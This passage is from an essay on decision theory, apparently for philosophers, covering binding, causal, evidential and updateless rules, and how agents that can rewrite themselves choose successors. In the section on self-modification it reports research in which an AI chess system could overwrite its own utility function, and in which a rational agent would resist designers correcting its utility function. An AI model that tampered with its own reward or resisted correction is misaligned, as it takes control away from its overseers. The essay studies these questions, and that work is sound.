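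The other responses avoid this loss. A sophisticated player foresees the second exchange and declines the first, while a resolute player accepts the first and declines the second. So the trick shows that naive choice leads to the loss, but not that the player's preferences are irrational.

Foresight doesn't always help. In a story that Meacham takes from the philosopher Reed Richter, a man believes that Death is waiting for him in either Damascus or Aleppo, having predicted where he will go. He starts halfway between the cities, an hour from each, with five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still outside. He is tired and thirsty and would like to arrive soon. If he follows CDT, then each time he becomes more confident that he will reach one city, he also becomes more confident that Death is there, and he turns around. He dithers for four hours and then goes to the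 nearer city. He can predict all of this at the start. (Schwarz has a related case in which a causal agent pays $60 to swap boxes, a loss that Schwarz says a better plan would have avoided.)

### Is the fault a missing ability to bind?

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) defends standard decision theory against cases like these. In its best-known example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that all the offers fit into two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. No single piece affects whether she accepts infinitely many, so at each offer she does better to accept. She accepts them all and ends with 1 − 10 = −9.

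If Eve could bind herself, she would commit to eating some large finite number of pieces, and so stay in Eden and get most of the apple. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rational agents who cannot bind themselves can be exploited in some situations, and that their inability to do so is not a defect in their rationality.

Meacham generalizes this into the principle that a bad result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents that cannot bind themselves. He then shows that the principle would change the debate about Newcomb's problem. Defenders of CDT often cite cases in which evidential agents end up poorer. In one, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win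 that bet.

A causal agent ignores the announcement, bets on the Yankees and expects to gain $7 over the series. An evidential agent always bets on the Red Sox, because it would rather win $2 than $1 and lose $1 than $2, and it expects to lose $7. But an evidential agent that could bind itself would commit to the Yankees before hearing any announcement, so under the principle the case no longer counts against EDT. Binding does not help a causal agent in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, because nothing the agent does can affect that forecast.

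Meacham rejects the principle. Adding a way to bind oneself creates a different decision problem, and good behaviour there doesn't excuse bad behaviour in the original. He accepts a weaker claim, that nobody should blame a theory for a result that no theory could avoid without binding. That doesn't rescue standard decision theory, because some rules do avoid these disasters. He constructs one, *cohesive decision theory*, which tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do. It scores a strategy by

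V(strategy) = Σ c₀(w, given the strategy) × u₀(w)

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, and c₀ and u₀ are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. The agent then performs the act that the best strategy assigns to its present situation. What it has learned still matters, because the strategy can assign different acts to different evidence. Unlike McClennen's rule, this one doesn't require the agent to have made a plan.

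Critics ask why anyone should act on initial probabilities that they have since revised. Meacham answers that if "reasonable" just means maximising expected utility by one's current beliefs, the complaint assumes that his rule is wrong. That is fair, but his opponents can likewise reply that his charge of disaster relies on judging a whole sequence of decisions from its start.

### Judging each moment alone

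Brian Hedden develops that reply into a theory called time-slice rationality. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem Like There Are?* explains his view that no *diachronic* requirements are fundamental. These requirements concern how an agent's attitudes fit together across time, whereas *synchronic* ones concern how they fit together at one time. *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (Hedden 2012) treats an agent's options as the decisions it can make now. On this view, a sequence of acts is not an option, so nobody is irrational merely for failing to choose the best sequence.

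*Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (Hedden, 2015) considers people who can foresee that their own desires will ruin them. Such a person may deserve sympathy, and may have reason to take precautions, without ever having chosen irrationally. In the lottery, this view permits sophisticated choice and binding, but it gives the player no reason to be resolute unless her earlier plan has changed something she cares about now.

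In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni argues against updateless theories by comparing an agent before and after an observation to two decision-makers with the same values but different evidence. The earlier one should bind the later one if it can. But its intention to act a certain way later doesn't bind the later one, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

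One objection is that all planning involves a gap between intending and acting, so a rational agent must give its intentions some authority. DiGiovanni answers that usually either nothing relevant changes during the gap or the intention itself settles what happens next. Neither is true when an agent has seen the contents of a transparent box and can still choose.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why the traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker, who would gladly rig a bomb to blow off her arm unless she pays, doesn't skip the bomb and simply pay. DiGiovanni compares the traveller to her own mother, who values the traveller's life as much as the traveller does. The mother finds the traveller and the driver already in town, and the driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that the mother burn $5. She has no reason to do it, because the rescue has already happened. The comparison works only if the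 traveller's later choice is as unconnected to the driver's prediction as her mother's choice is. An updateless theorist will deny this, because the driver predicted the traveller's own choice.

DiGiovanni concedes that an agent might benefit from convincing itself beforehand that updatelessness is rational. But people may mistake an intention for a commitment and give up benefits later without having gained anything earlier.

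Denying that plans have any authority of their own still seems odd. *Reasons without Persons*, a review of Hedden's book, gives the example of finishing a degree, which takes years and seems to need a stable intention. Hedden's supporters can explain much of the student's persistence by present reasons, such as the courses already passed, but those reasons are missing in the cases where updateless theories differ from other theories in what they recommend.

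### Plans that an agent does better to abandon

As in his betting example, Schwarz finds that inconsistency can earn an agent more money in a problem with two buttons. The agent chooses whether to press the first button, then whether to press the second. A predictor has foreseen both choices. If it expected the agent to press only the first button, the agent gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 for anything else. If it expected any other behaviour, the agent gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise.

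The agent follows the same version of CDT as in that example, picking the most favourable option that still looks best when it expects to take it. Among whole plans, only pressing both buttons qualifies. If the agent expects to press only the first, it would rather press neither and collect $15. If it expects to press neither, or only the second, it would rather press both. The best plan that qualifies is therefore worth $10.

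Once the agent has pressed the first button, it can no longer get the $15. Leaving the second button alone also becomes an acceptable choice, and if the agent expects to do that, it expects to get $12. The agent abandons its plan, as the predictor foresaw, and gets $12. If it had bound itself to its best plan at the start, it would have gotten $10.

According to Schwarz, this happens because having the power to choose a whole plan can be evidence that the predictor has arranged something worse for the agent. He proves that this is the only reason an agent following this version of CDT can fail to carry out a plan it could rationally choose, except in some cases where the agent doesn't know how it would later choose between equally good options. Outside those cases, an agent following a more permissive version, which accepts any option that looks best given that the agent takes it, can always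 carry out such a plan. But his results assume that the agent learns nothing relevant about the world between the choices, so they don't cover Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes or counterfactual mugging, where the agent changes its choice because of what it has learned.

### Advising an agent or designing one

Abram Demski's essay *Coherent Care* (February 2026) traces much of this dispute to two ideas of what decision theory is for. On the *advice* view, a decision theorist recommends an action to an agent, given the agent's beliefs and available actions, which Demski together calls a decision-point. On the *design* view, the theorist chooses a whole decision procedure, which takes any decision-point and returns an action. A decision problem is then a process that can be run with different procedures to see how each performs. The process may run the procedure on several decision-points,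 including hypothetical ones, but may not read its code.

Some agents don't fit the problem they are given, a difficulty that is visible on the design view but not on the advice view. In Yudkowsky's chewing-gum case, a causal agent always chews, so chewing is no sign of the gene among agents like it. If this agent is told that its own chewing is such a sign, it has been given a false belief. Demski argues that we shouldn't criticise a procedure for how it handles beliefs that don't match its situation, and calls a problem *calibrated* for a procedure if the beliefs it supplies do match that situation.

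One of his two definitions, *observation calibration*, requires the agent's probabilities to equal the true probabilities conditional on what it observes, unless the observation has probability zero. The transparent-boxes problem meets this requirement whatever procedure the agent uses. An agent that would take both boxes never actually sees the second box full, but the predictor may still ask what the agent would do if it saw that. Someone who scores procedures by their average result on such problems will favour one-boxing, and paying in counterfactual mugging.

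Under *subjective-state calibration*, whenever a problem depends on what the agent would choose, the agent's confidence in its beliefs must match how often they are true, even inside a predictor's hypothetical. The predictor must therefore imagine an agent that knows only that the box *appears* full and that it may itself be part of the prediction, rather than one that is wrongly certain the box is full. Subjective-state calibration suits theories that update, because this agent can update on everything it knows and still have a reason to take one box, just as an agent might pay Omega if it suspected that it was the simulated copy.

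Demski leans toward observation calibration because it seems to allow more problems, though he says he might come to think the two are equally expressive. Calibration itself is also open to challenge. The philosopher David Lewis, a leading defender of CDT, thought decision theory should also advise agents who are only partly rational and don't know themselves well. Demski replies that a designer has no reason to build in such flaws, but he accepts that real agents can be badly mistaken and that a theory of learning would eventually have to replace the calibration requirement.

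### Do the two kinds of theory answer different questions?

A *compatibilist* about this dispute says that updateless theories identify the best policy while CDT and EDT identify the best action, so they needn't disagree. William MacAskill describes a form of CDT that similarly separates the right act from the right sort of person to be. Causal theorists who advise people to become one-boxers also make this distinction. The LessWrong post *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem* similarly argues that textbook expected utility theory already explains the puzzle without a new decision theory.

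The compatibilist is right that "Which plan was best before the draw?" and "Which option is best now, by my present beliefs?" are different questions, and that their answers can differ without contradiction. But an agent in counterfactual mugging still has to either hand over the money or keep it. Updateless theorists say that it should hand the money over, and defenders of CDT disagree, even though they can accept that it would have been good to be an agent that pays.

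Demski argues against compatibilism on the grounds that the design view supplies a common score, the average utility a procedure earns in a calibrated problem. This argument succeeds for anyone who accepts both observation calibration and the average. DiGiovanni would reject the average because it gives weight to branches the agent now knows are unreal, which favors the prior from the outset.

*Coherent Care* gives another argument, based on what makes something a single agent. The parts of an animal mostly serve common purposes, and Demski thinks good advice to the different moments of an agent shouldn't set them against each other. One way to make this precise is to forbid any procedure that could be changed to make some of its decision-points better off, by their own preferences, and none worse off. That rule doesn't require an agent to pay Omega. After heads, the agent may care only about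 utility in the world where the coin really landed heads, so paying would make that decision-point worse off. Demski allows for this by treating how the coin landed as part of the agent's uncertainty about what it values, though he says the idea is unfinished.

The compatibilist reply does not reconcile the two sides, and Demski's arguments don't compel an opponent to give up updating. Both sides agree that an agent that foresees the conflict should bind itself before the evidence arrives if it can easily do so, but they disagree about what an agent should do once it has missed that chance.

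## How to work out what an updating agent would turn itself into

Suppose an agent fails the consistency test and can rewrite the part of itself that makes decisions. The successor it creates depends on its beliefs and decision rule at the time, so it may create a different one if it waits an hour.

### The pull to self-modify

An agent's incentive to carry out a self-modification m, or its *pull* toward m, is

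pull(m) = V(m) − V(no change) − cost − (chance of error × loss from error)

V(m) is the expected utility of making modification m, and V(no change) is the expected utility of making none. The agent computes both using its current decision rule and beliefs. A causal agent considers what the modification would cause, while an evidential agent conditions on making it. If several modifications are available, the agent picks the one with the highest V(m), provided it exceeds V(no change).

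V(no change) has to reflect what the unmodified agent will actually do later, which may differ from its best plan. If the agent wrongly expects to pay Omega anyway, it will see no reason to modify itself to pay.

Before Omega scans it, an agent that knows it would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging expects $0 if it stays as it is and $45 if it modifies itself to pay. Its incentive to self-modify is therefore $45 minus the costs. If the modification costs $2 and has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that would lose the agent $300, the incentive falls to $40. If the agent also thinks it has only a one in a thousand chance of ever meeting Omega, the expected gain before costs is 4.5 cents, so it does not modify itself.

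An agent's incentive to self-modify changes as events unfold, and at different times for causal and evidential agents. The figures below leave out costs and errors.

| When the agent could make itself pay | Pull for a causal agent | Pull for an evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before Omega scans it | $45 | $45 |
| After the scan, before it sees the coin | −$5 | $45 |
| After it sees heads | −$10 | −$10 |

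By the last row, either agent would spend up to $10 to stop someone else from making the change.

### Why timing matters to a causal agent

Suppose a causal agent will face Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. If the predictor will examine the agent after the rewrite, the agent expects $900,000 as a one-boxer and $101,000 as a two-boxer, so its incentive to become a one-boxer is $799,000. If the predictor has already examined the agent, the rewrite only gives up the $1,000 in the transparent box, so the incentive is −$1,000.

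Soares and Fallenstein show both results in a single story using the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. At time 1, a causal agent can modify itself. At time 2, someone copies it. At time 3, the original and the copy can each modify themselves, and at time 4 they play each other.

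At time 1, the agent sees that any change it makes will pass to its copy. Becoming a cooperator is worth 2 and not changing is worth 1, so the pull is 1. If it misses that chance, then at time 3 it assigns some probability p to the other player's cooperating and treats p as fixed. The two players run the same program and will make the same choice, but a causal agent ignores this connection because neither choice causes the other. Cooperating is therefore worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so the pull is −1.

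The agent wants the same things at both times, but its answer changes because its choice can affect fewer things by the later time. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a causal agent that modifies itself at time t will make its successor always choose whatever causal reasoning at time t would have ranked best.

### Son-of-CDT

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* calls this successor "Son-of-CDT" and gives the example of a causal agent that gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am. The agent wants its later self to take one box if Omega learned about its brain after 7am, and both boxes if Omega learned about it earlier. It also wants its later self to cooperate with a clone made after 7am and defect against one made before, even though the earlier clone will rewrite itself in the same way at 7am. The agent doesn't need to foresee the specific problems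 it will face, because its successor can apply the same rule to all of them.

An updateless agent would take one box no matter when Omega scanned it. To see why the causal agent doesn't turn itself into an updateless agent, suppose it expects to face Newcomb's problem twice that afternoon. Omega scanned it at 6am for one of the problems and will scan it at 8am for the other. Let q be the probability that the opaque box in the 6am problem is full.

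| Successor | Value of both problems, by the causal agent at 7am | Value of both problems, by an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CDT | $1,000,000 × q + $102,000 | $202,000 |
| UDT | $1,000,000 × q + $900,000 | $1,800,000 |
| Son-of-CDT | $1,000,000 × q + $901,000 | $1,001,000 |

The outsider knows that Omega foresees the rewrite itself and is right 90% of the time, even when using the 6am scan, and so calculates that UDT would earn $799,000 more than Son-of-CDT. The causal agent still prefers Son-of-CDT by $1,000 because it treats q as the same in every row.

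A causal agent that wants money does not always choose the successor that ends up with the most, because it counts only money that its choice would bring about. At 7am, nothing it does can change a scan from 6am. If launching a successor made Omega scan again, the agent would choose UDT, but Son-of-CDT would do just as well because the second scan would come after 7am.

The cut-off does not move forward. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, if the successor creates further agents, they all keep as their cut-off the moment when the original CDT agent first wrote the code. Two initially identical agents can therefore end up permanently different. Suppose one of them rewrites itself at 7am and the other can't do so until noon. Omega scans both at 9am and offers them the boxes at 1pm. The agent that changed at 7am takes one box, and the agent that changed at noon takes both.

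An agent also can't set the cut-off earlier than its own beginning. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a problem called Retro Blackmail. A researcher has a copy of an agent's original program and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent can rewrite itself to refuse.

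Let r be the agent's probability that the researcher will release the virus. The researcher reasons from the agent's original program, so a causal agent treats r as fixed. Refusing has an expected cost of $150 million × r and paying has an expected cost of $100 million × r, so rewriting itself to refuse would lose the agent $50 million × r in expectation. If the agent were certain that the virus was coming, it would pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite. Yet the researcher would never release the virus if the original program implied that the agent would make this rewrite. The causal agent would turn down the rewrite even before the researcher obtained the program, because the researcher's prediction depends on the original program.

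Soares and Fallenstein use this case against the hope that designers could give an AI system a flawed decision rule and leave it to repair the rule itself. Their argument succeeds against anyone who accepts that the agent's decision and the researcher's prediction of it should vary together. A causal theorist can reply that the agent is right by its own standard, because after a release it does lose less by paying.

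### The same calculation for an evidential agent

An evidential agent takes one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, so it has no incentive to change, however early the scan. With transparent boxes and a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the binding described earlier raises its expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010, a gain of $979,010. This agent still has that incentive after the predictor has filled the boxes, as long as it hasn't looked inside. The incentive disappears when the agent learns something that breaks the correlation between its choice and the outcome. Once it has seen the million, for example, it would lose $1,000 by binding itself.

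Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT is unstable "for similar reasons" to CDT. Another of their blackmail problems shows how. An agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who predicts the agent perfectly, finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then sends the agent a message asking for $100 million in exactly two cases:

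- There is no scandal, and the researcher predicts that the agent will pay.
- There is a scandal, and the researcher predicts that the agent will refuse.

The message explains all of this. An evidential agent that receives it reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. It therefore pays, although paying can't prevent a scandal.

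Before any message arrives, the same agent ranks the policies in the opposite order. If its policy is to pay, it loses $100 million with probability 0.996 and $150 million with probability 0.004, an expected loss of $100.2 million. If its policy is to refuse, it loses $150 million only if there is a real scandal, an expected loss of $0.6 million. The incentive to become a refuser is therefore $99.6 million before the message arrives and −$50 million afterward.

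An evidential agent's successor evaluates policies using the probabilities the agent had when it rewrote itself, so it is updateless only about evidence the agent learns afterward. Suppose Omega tosses its coin at 8am and the agent learns the result at 9am. If the agent rewrites itself at 8:30, its successor will pay on heads. If it waits until 9:30 and the coin landed heads, its successor will refuse. These results assume that the agent's decision to rewrite itself is as good a sign of Omega's prediction as its later choice would be, which is not guaranteed.

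### Taking money from a causal agent

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. The buyer and seller both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

Whichever box the buyer chooses contains money with probability 0.25, so he loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). An evidential agent therefore buys nothing.

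A causal agent treats the contents of the boxes as fixed. It knows that the seller predicted at most one purchase, so at least one box contains money. The two boxes' probabilities of containing money therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or higher. Buying that box seems to gain the agent at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so it buys the box. Once it has paid, it agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

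In the second version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to let the buyer cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20, without trying to predict whether he will accept. A causal buyer treats his own choice on Tuesday as something to forecast. He expects to buy a box and lose $0.25, so he pays the $0.20. He has lost money for certain, although he could have kept it all by turning down both offers.

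Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the buyer can't commit himself on Monday, but being able to wouldn't necessarily help him. If he could rewrite himself on Saturday, before the prediction, he would make himself buy nothing, and the pull toward doing so would be $0.25. By Monday, the seller has already made her prediction. Suppose he thinks she is equally likely to have predicted either box. He then calculates, on causal grounds, that committing to the left-hand box is worth $0.50, compared with −$0.25 for staying as he is. The pull toward committing to buy is therefore $0.75, three times the pull toward becoming a non-buyer. He would commit to buying a box, and if the seller foresaw this with her usual accuracy, he would still lose $0.25 on average.

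#### How a causal theorist might reply

The simplest of the replies Oesterheld and Conitzer consider is that nobody could predict a proper causal agent well enough, but the seller doesn't need much accuracy. If she is right with probability 0.5 + e, she can make a profit by replacing the $3 with any amount between $2 and $2 / (1 − 2e). At 55% accuracy, the upper limit is about $2.22. A seller who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

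The buyer might toss a coin to make himself unpredictable, but a causal agent never strictly prefers to do this, and the seller can discourage it by emptying both boxes if she sees him toss one. A causal theorist could dismiss the problem as irrelevant, but it closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which causal theorists themselves use to distinguish their view from EDT.

A better defence is the one causal theorists already give for Newcomb's problem, that early and late choices have different effects because the scan happens between them. An evidential agent facing transparent boxes can likewise point to the moment it looked inside. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that nothing like this happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer learns nothing, and he loses no influence over the boxes because the seller made her prediction before either choice. The only change is that he stops forecasting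 Tuesday's choice and starts treating it as his own.

*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* explains that the simplest case for taking both boxes relies on the principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that a specific alternative would leave you better off. Arif Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports applying it to sequences of choices. The buyer violates the extended principle, because refusing both offers would leave him $0.20 better off. Someone who agrees with Hedden that a sequence is not an option can reject the extension and say that on Monday the buyer chose the better of his two options.

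Some replies change CDT. One adds *ratifiability*, the requirement from the two-button problem that an option must still look best once the agent expects to take it. If the buyer in the box sale has no coin to flip, no option passes, because he prefers the other box once he knows he will buy one, and wants a box if he knows he will buy neither. Another reply gives the buyer several probability distributions and has him judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. He then declines both boxes, because each is probably empty under one of the distributions, and he can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

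Under a further proposal, "policy-CDT", the agent follows the policy it would have committed to before its first decision. This avoids the $0.20 fee but still loses money on average in the one-day version of the sale, where there is no earlier decision. As with Son-of-CDT, the agent's choice also depends on the time from which its policies are evaluated, which a trivial decision can change. Suppose a predictor scans an agent on Friday and offers it Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If the agent had to decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, policy-CDT evaluates its policies from Thursday, before the scan, and the agent takes one box. Without the peppermint decision, policy-CDT evaluates them from Saturday, after the scan, and the agent takes both.

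Oesterheld and Conitzer call the one-day sale a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT. The Monday version seems stronger, because the causal agent himself accepts the figure of −$0.25 when he pays the fee, whereas in the one-day version he disputes it until after he has bought the box.

### When there is no pull

An agent that faces no predictor may have no reason to change its policy, but this depends on how it scores its future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study an agent that acts in a series of steps. Each action both does something to the world and selects the policy or utility function the agent will have at the next step. The agent can make any such change at any time. They compare three *value functions*, or ways of scoring what will happen:

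- A *hedonistic* value function scores future events by the utility function the agent will have at the time.
- An *ignorant* one uses the agent's current utility function but assumes that its current policy will go on choosing its actions, whatever it does to itself.
- A *realistic* one uses the current utility function and predicts future actions from the policy the agent will actually have.

In one example, an AI system plays chess through a text interface and gets utility for winning. It discovers a command that replaces its utility function with one that assigns the maximum, 1, to every outcome. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and that the system wins 60% of its games now but would win only 10% after the replacement.

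| Value function | Value per game if it stays as it is | Value per game if it types the command | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each result. For a hedonistic agent, switching to the utility function that is always 1 is an optimal policy. An ignorant agent is indifferent between modifications, so it has no incentive to change itself but may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will adopt only policies that remain optimal under its original utility function.

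The proof for the realistic agent works one step at a time. Suppose the agent considers switching to a policy that would act badly after some possible observation. It assigns that observation a positive probability, predicts the bad action and scores it by its current utility function. It therefore values switching less than keeping a policy that acts well, so it doesn't switch. The same argument applies at each later step. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

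This result depends on an assumption that Everitt and colleagues call modification independence. Under this assumption, the agent's beliefs about its next observation depend on its past observations and what it has done to the world, but not on how it has modified itself. They describe this as mainly a technical assumption, reasonable if the environment can't react to the agent's internals. It also rules out a predictor of the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, whether the agent sees a full box depends on the policy it has adopted, even before it has acted on the world.

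An ordinary planner passes the consistency test under two conditions, and both hold when there are no predictors. Everitt and colleagues also use a constant discount rate, which rules out the preference reversals of a hyperbolic discounter. In their setting, a realistic agent's later choices therefore don't conflict with its plan, so it has no inconsistency to repair.

The theorem covers only the situations the agent reaches. A later policy may prescribe bad actions after a history that its own actions prevent. This does no harm in the theorem's setting, but it would matter in Parfit's hitchhiker, where what the traveller would do in town determines whether she gets there.

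It is not always desirable for an agent to leave its policy alone, either. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent would resist designers who wanted to correct a mistake in its utility function. It might also remove a routine that makes it explore, since exploring usually lowers its expected utility.

### Wanting to be bound and having reason to pay

If an agent bound itself before Omega's scan to pay on heads, it pays because its new rule requires it. An agent that missed the chance would lose $10 by paying once it sees heads. It would have gained $45 by binding itself, as calculated earlier, but that gives it no reason to hand over $10 now unless we add the premise that an agent should act as it would have bound itself to act. Soares and Fallenstein accept this premise when they recommend choosing whole policies, and Meacham builds it into cohesive decision theory.

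The philosopher James Joyce rejects the inference in a dialogue that Arbital quotes. Rachel takes both boxes and Irene takes one. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the type who takes one. Rachel says she does, but only in the sense that she wishes she had Irene's options, which doesn't mean she approves of Irene's choice. She says she is right to take the extra $1,000 given the options she actually has.

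Arbital replies that Rachel's own reasoning determines her type as she decides, so she could just as well treat her type as under her control rather than as a fact she discovers and has to accept. Rachel can agree that her reasoning determines her type and still deny that it affects whether the money is in the box, since that was settled before she began. Whether she is right depends on what counts as a consequence of her choice, and an agent has to answer that question before it can calculate its incentive to self-modify.

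A strong incentive to adopt a rule doesn't show that the rule is good. In Yudkowsky's example of the superintelligence that threatens an agent's daughter, the agent has an enormous incentive to start choosing by alphabetical order, but nobody concludes that an agent under no threat should choose that way. A defender of updateless theories can answer that the superintelligence rewards a way of thinking, whereas Omega rewards only what the agent would do. That distinction is reasonable, but it depends on a view about which problems are fair tests, not on the size of the incentive.

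The principle that agents should act as they would have bound themselves to act does not lead from CDT to UDT. Soares and Fallenstein consider a CDT agent that chooses whole policies. It refuses to pay a blackmailer who predicts its present policy, but it still pays in Retro Blackmail, because it treats a prediction made from its original program as beyond its control. To refuse there too, the agent needs a different account of what its choice affects.

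## How to state an updateless decision rule

An updateless agent counts everything that depends on its policy as affected by its choice, including predictions that someone made long before. Wei Dai has stated two such rules, UDT 1.0 in *Towards a New Decision Theory* and UDT 1.1 in a 2010 post, *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*.

### UDT 1.0

The first rule chooses one action at a time. In the notation of Demski and colleagues, slightly simplified, it is

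π\*(o) = argmax over a in A(o) of E(u | π\*(o) = a)

| Symbol | Meaning | In counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|
| o | The observation the agent has made | The coin landed heads and Omega asks for $10 |
| A(o) | The actions available after o | Pay, refuse |
| π\* | The agent's own policy | Whatever the agent does when asked |
| u | Utility | Dollars won or lost |
| E(u \| ...) | The average of u by the prior, supposing that the statement after the bar is true | Heads and tails each have probability 0.5 |
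| argmax | The option that makes the quantity after it largest | The better of paying and refusing |

EDT would also condition on the observation, as a fact the agent now knows. As LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains, UDT 1.0 leaves it out of the condition and uses it only to determine which entry in the policy the agent is filling in.

The symbol π\* has two meanings in the formula. On the left it stands for the policy the rule produces, and after the bar it is the agent's own name for that policy, so "π\*(o) = a" means roughly "I do a". An agent that already knew it would pay could not sensibly suppose that it refuses, so the formula only works while the agent is unsure what it will do. The definition is also circular, because the policy depends on the agent's reasoning about that policy. Demski and colleagues point out that a programmer can resolve this with a quine, a program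 that contains a description of its own code.

In counterfactual mugging, an agent that has seen heads still values the two policies as it did before the toss, at $45 for paying and $0 for refusing, so it pays. It can also pay when Omega's predictions are imperfect. Let d be the amount by which paying raises the probability that Omega predicts payment. Paying costs $10 half the time and adds an expected $100 × d the other half, so the agent pays whenever d is above 0.1. *Towards a New Decision Theory* writes the problem as a short computer program with Nesov's original stakes, where d only has to be above 0.01.

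An agent that never updates can still respond to evidence. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. The agent draws them one by one and states a probability of red before each draw, and a logarithmic scoring rule rewards it for accuracy. The policy with the best average score is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 0.5 at first and 4/9 after one red ball, just as an updating agent would.

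### UDT 1.1

The second rule chooses the whole policy:

π\* = argmax over π in Π of E(u | π\* = π)

Π is the set of all policies available to the agent. The agent scores each policy by the prior, without using its observation, and picks the best. It then looks up the action that policy prescribes for what it has observed. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, a short formal restatement of both rules, notes that an agent that remembers its best policy never has to calculate another expected utility.

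UDT 1.1 also pays in counterfactual mugging. The two rules must prescribe the same action there because the problem has only one choice point, so choosing an action is the same as choosing a policy.

Dai had assumed that choosing the best action in each situation would generally produce the best overall policy, because UDT 1.0 accounts for the logical connections between an agent's choices in different situations. The 2010 post reports an apparent counterexample.

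### A problem that separates the two rules

Demski and colleagues describe a simple problem of this type. An experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, then asks again, telling it that this is the second request. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

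UDT 1.1 compares four policies, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and presses green both times.

An agent using UDT 1.0 chooses only its response to the present request, so it needs a belief about its response to the other one. Suppose it assigns probability q to pressing green at the other request, whatever it does now. Pressing green is then worth $10 × q and pressing red is worth $5 × (1 − q), so it presses red if q is below 1/3. If q is 0.2, green is worth $2 and red $4. An agent that reasons this way at both requests gets $5, when pressing green both times would have earned it $10.

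The agent's belief about itself may even be correct, as it is when the agent expects to press red at the other request and does. *UDT1.01*, a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, compares the agent in its different situations to players in a game who all want the same thing. Such players can settle into a Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing only their own move, even when they would all be better off changing together.

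The result depends on the agent being able to tell the requests apart. If they looked identical, there would be only one observation and one entry in the policy, and UDT 1.0 would press green every time. It would also press green if it were sure that its two choices would match, since green would then be worth $10 and red $5. Dai was relying on this kind of connection, but the formula doesn't ensure that the agent believes in it.

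The problem also arises without memory loss. In LessWrong's version, someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if it would have chosen differently after the other result. The threshold is again 1/3.

Believing that one's copies will choose alike can also be unhelpful. *UDT2 and Against UD+ASSA* restates the problem that led Dai to UDT 1.1. Omega copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and picks option A or option B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they pick different options and nothing otherwise. A copy that is sure the other will choose as it does expects nothing from either option. UDT 1.1 can select the policy "A if my number is 1, B if it is 2". The reverse policy is just as good, so the copies must break the tie in the same way, which they will do if they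 run the same program and it lists the policies in a fixed order.

### Why UDT 1.0 would rewrite itself

UDT 1.0 fails the consistency test in the button problem because it presses red, although the best policy by its prior is to press green. It can only change one entry of the policy at a time, and changing either entry alone makes things worse. Updating can't be the cause, since UDT 1.0 doesn't update.

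An action that edits the agent's code can change two entries together. Suppose the agent has a third option at the first request, to press green and force itself to press green at the second request. If it correctly expects that it would otherwise press red the second time, then pressing red now is worth $5, pressing green now without the edit is worth nothing, and the edit is worth $10. The agent therefore has a $5 incentive to make the edit, less any costs. By the second request, the opportunity is gone, because the agent can no longer change the first press and has no later press to force.

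This edit fixes only one problem. An agent that expected many such problems, with payoffs it couldn't list in advance, would have reason to install a rule that coordinates its choices whatever the payoffs are. UDT 1.1 carries out the best available policy as a whole, and nothing can do better by the agent's prior. Demski and colleagues therefore describe the incentive as one to modify itself "towards UDT 1.1".

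### What it means to suppose that the policy gives an action

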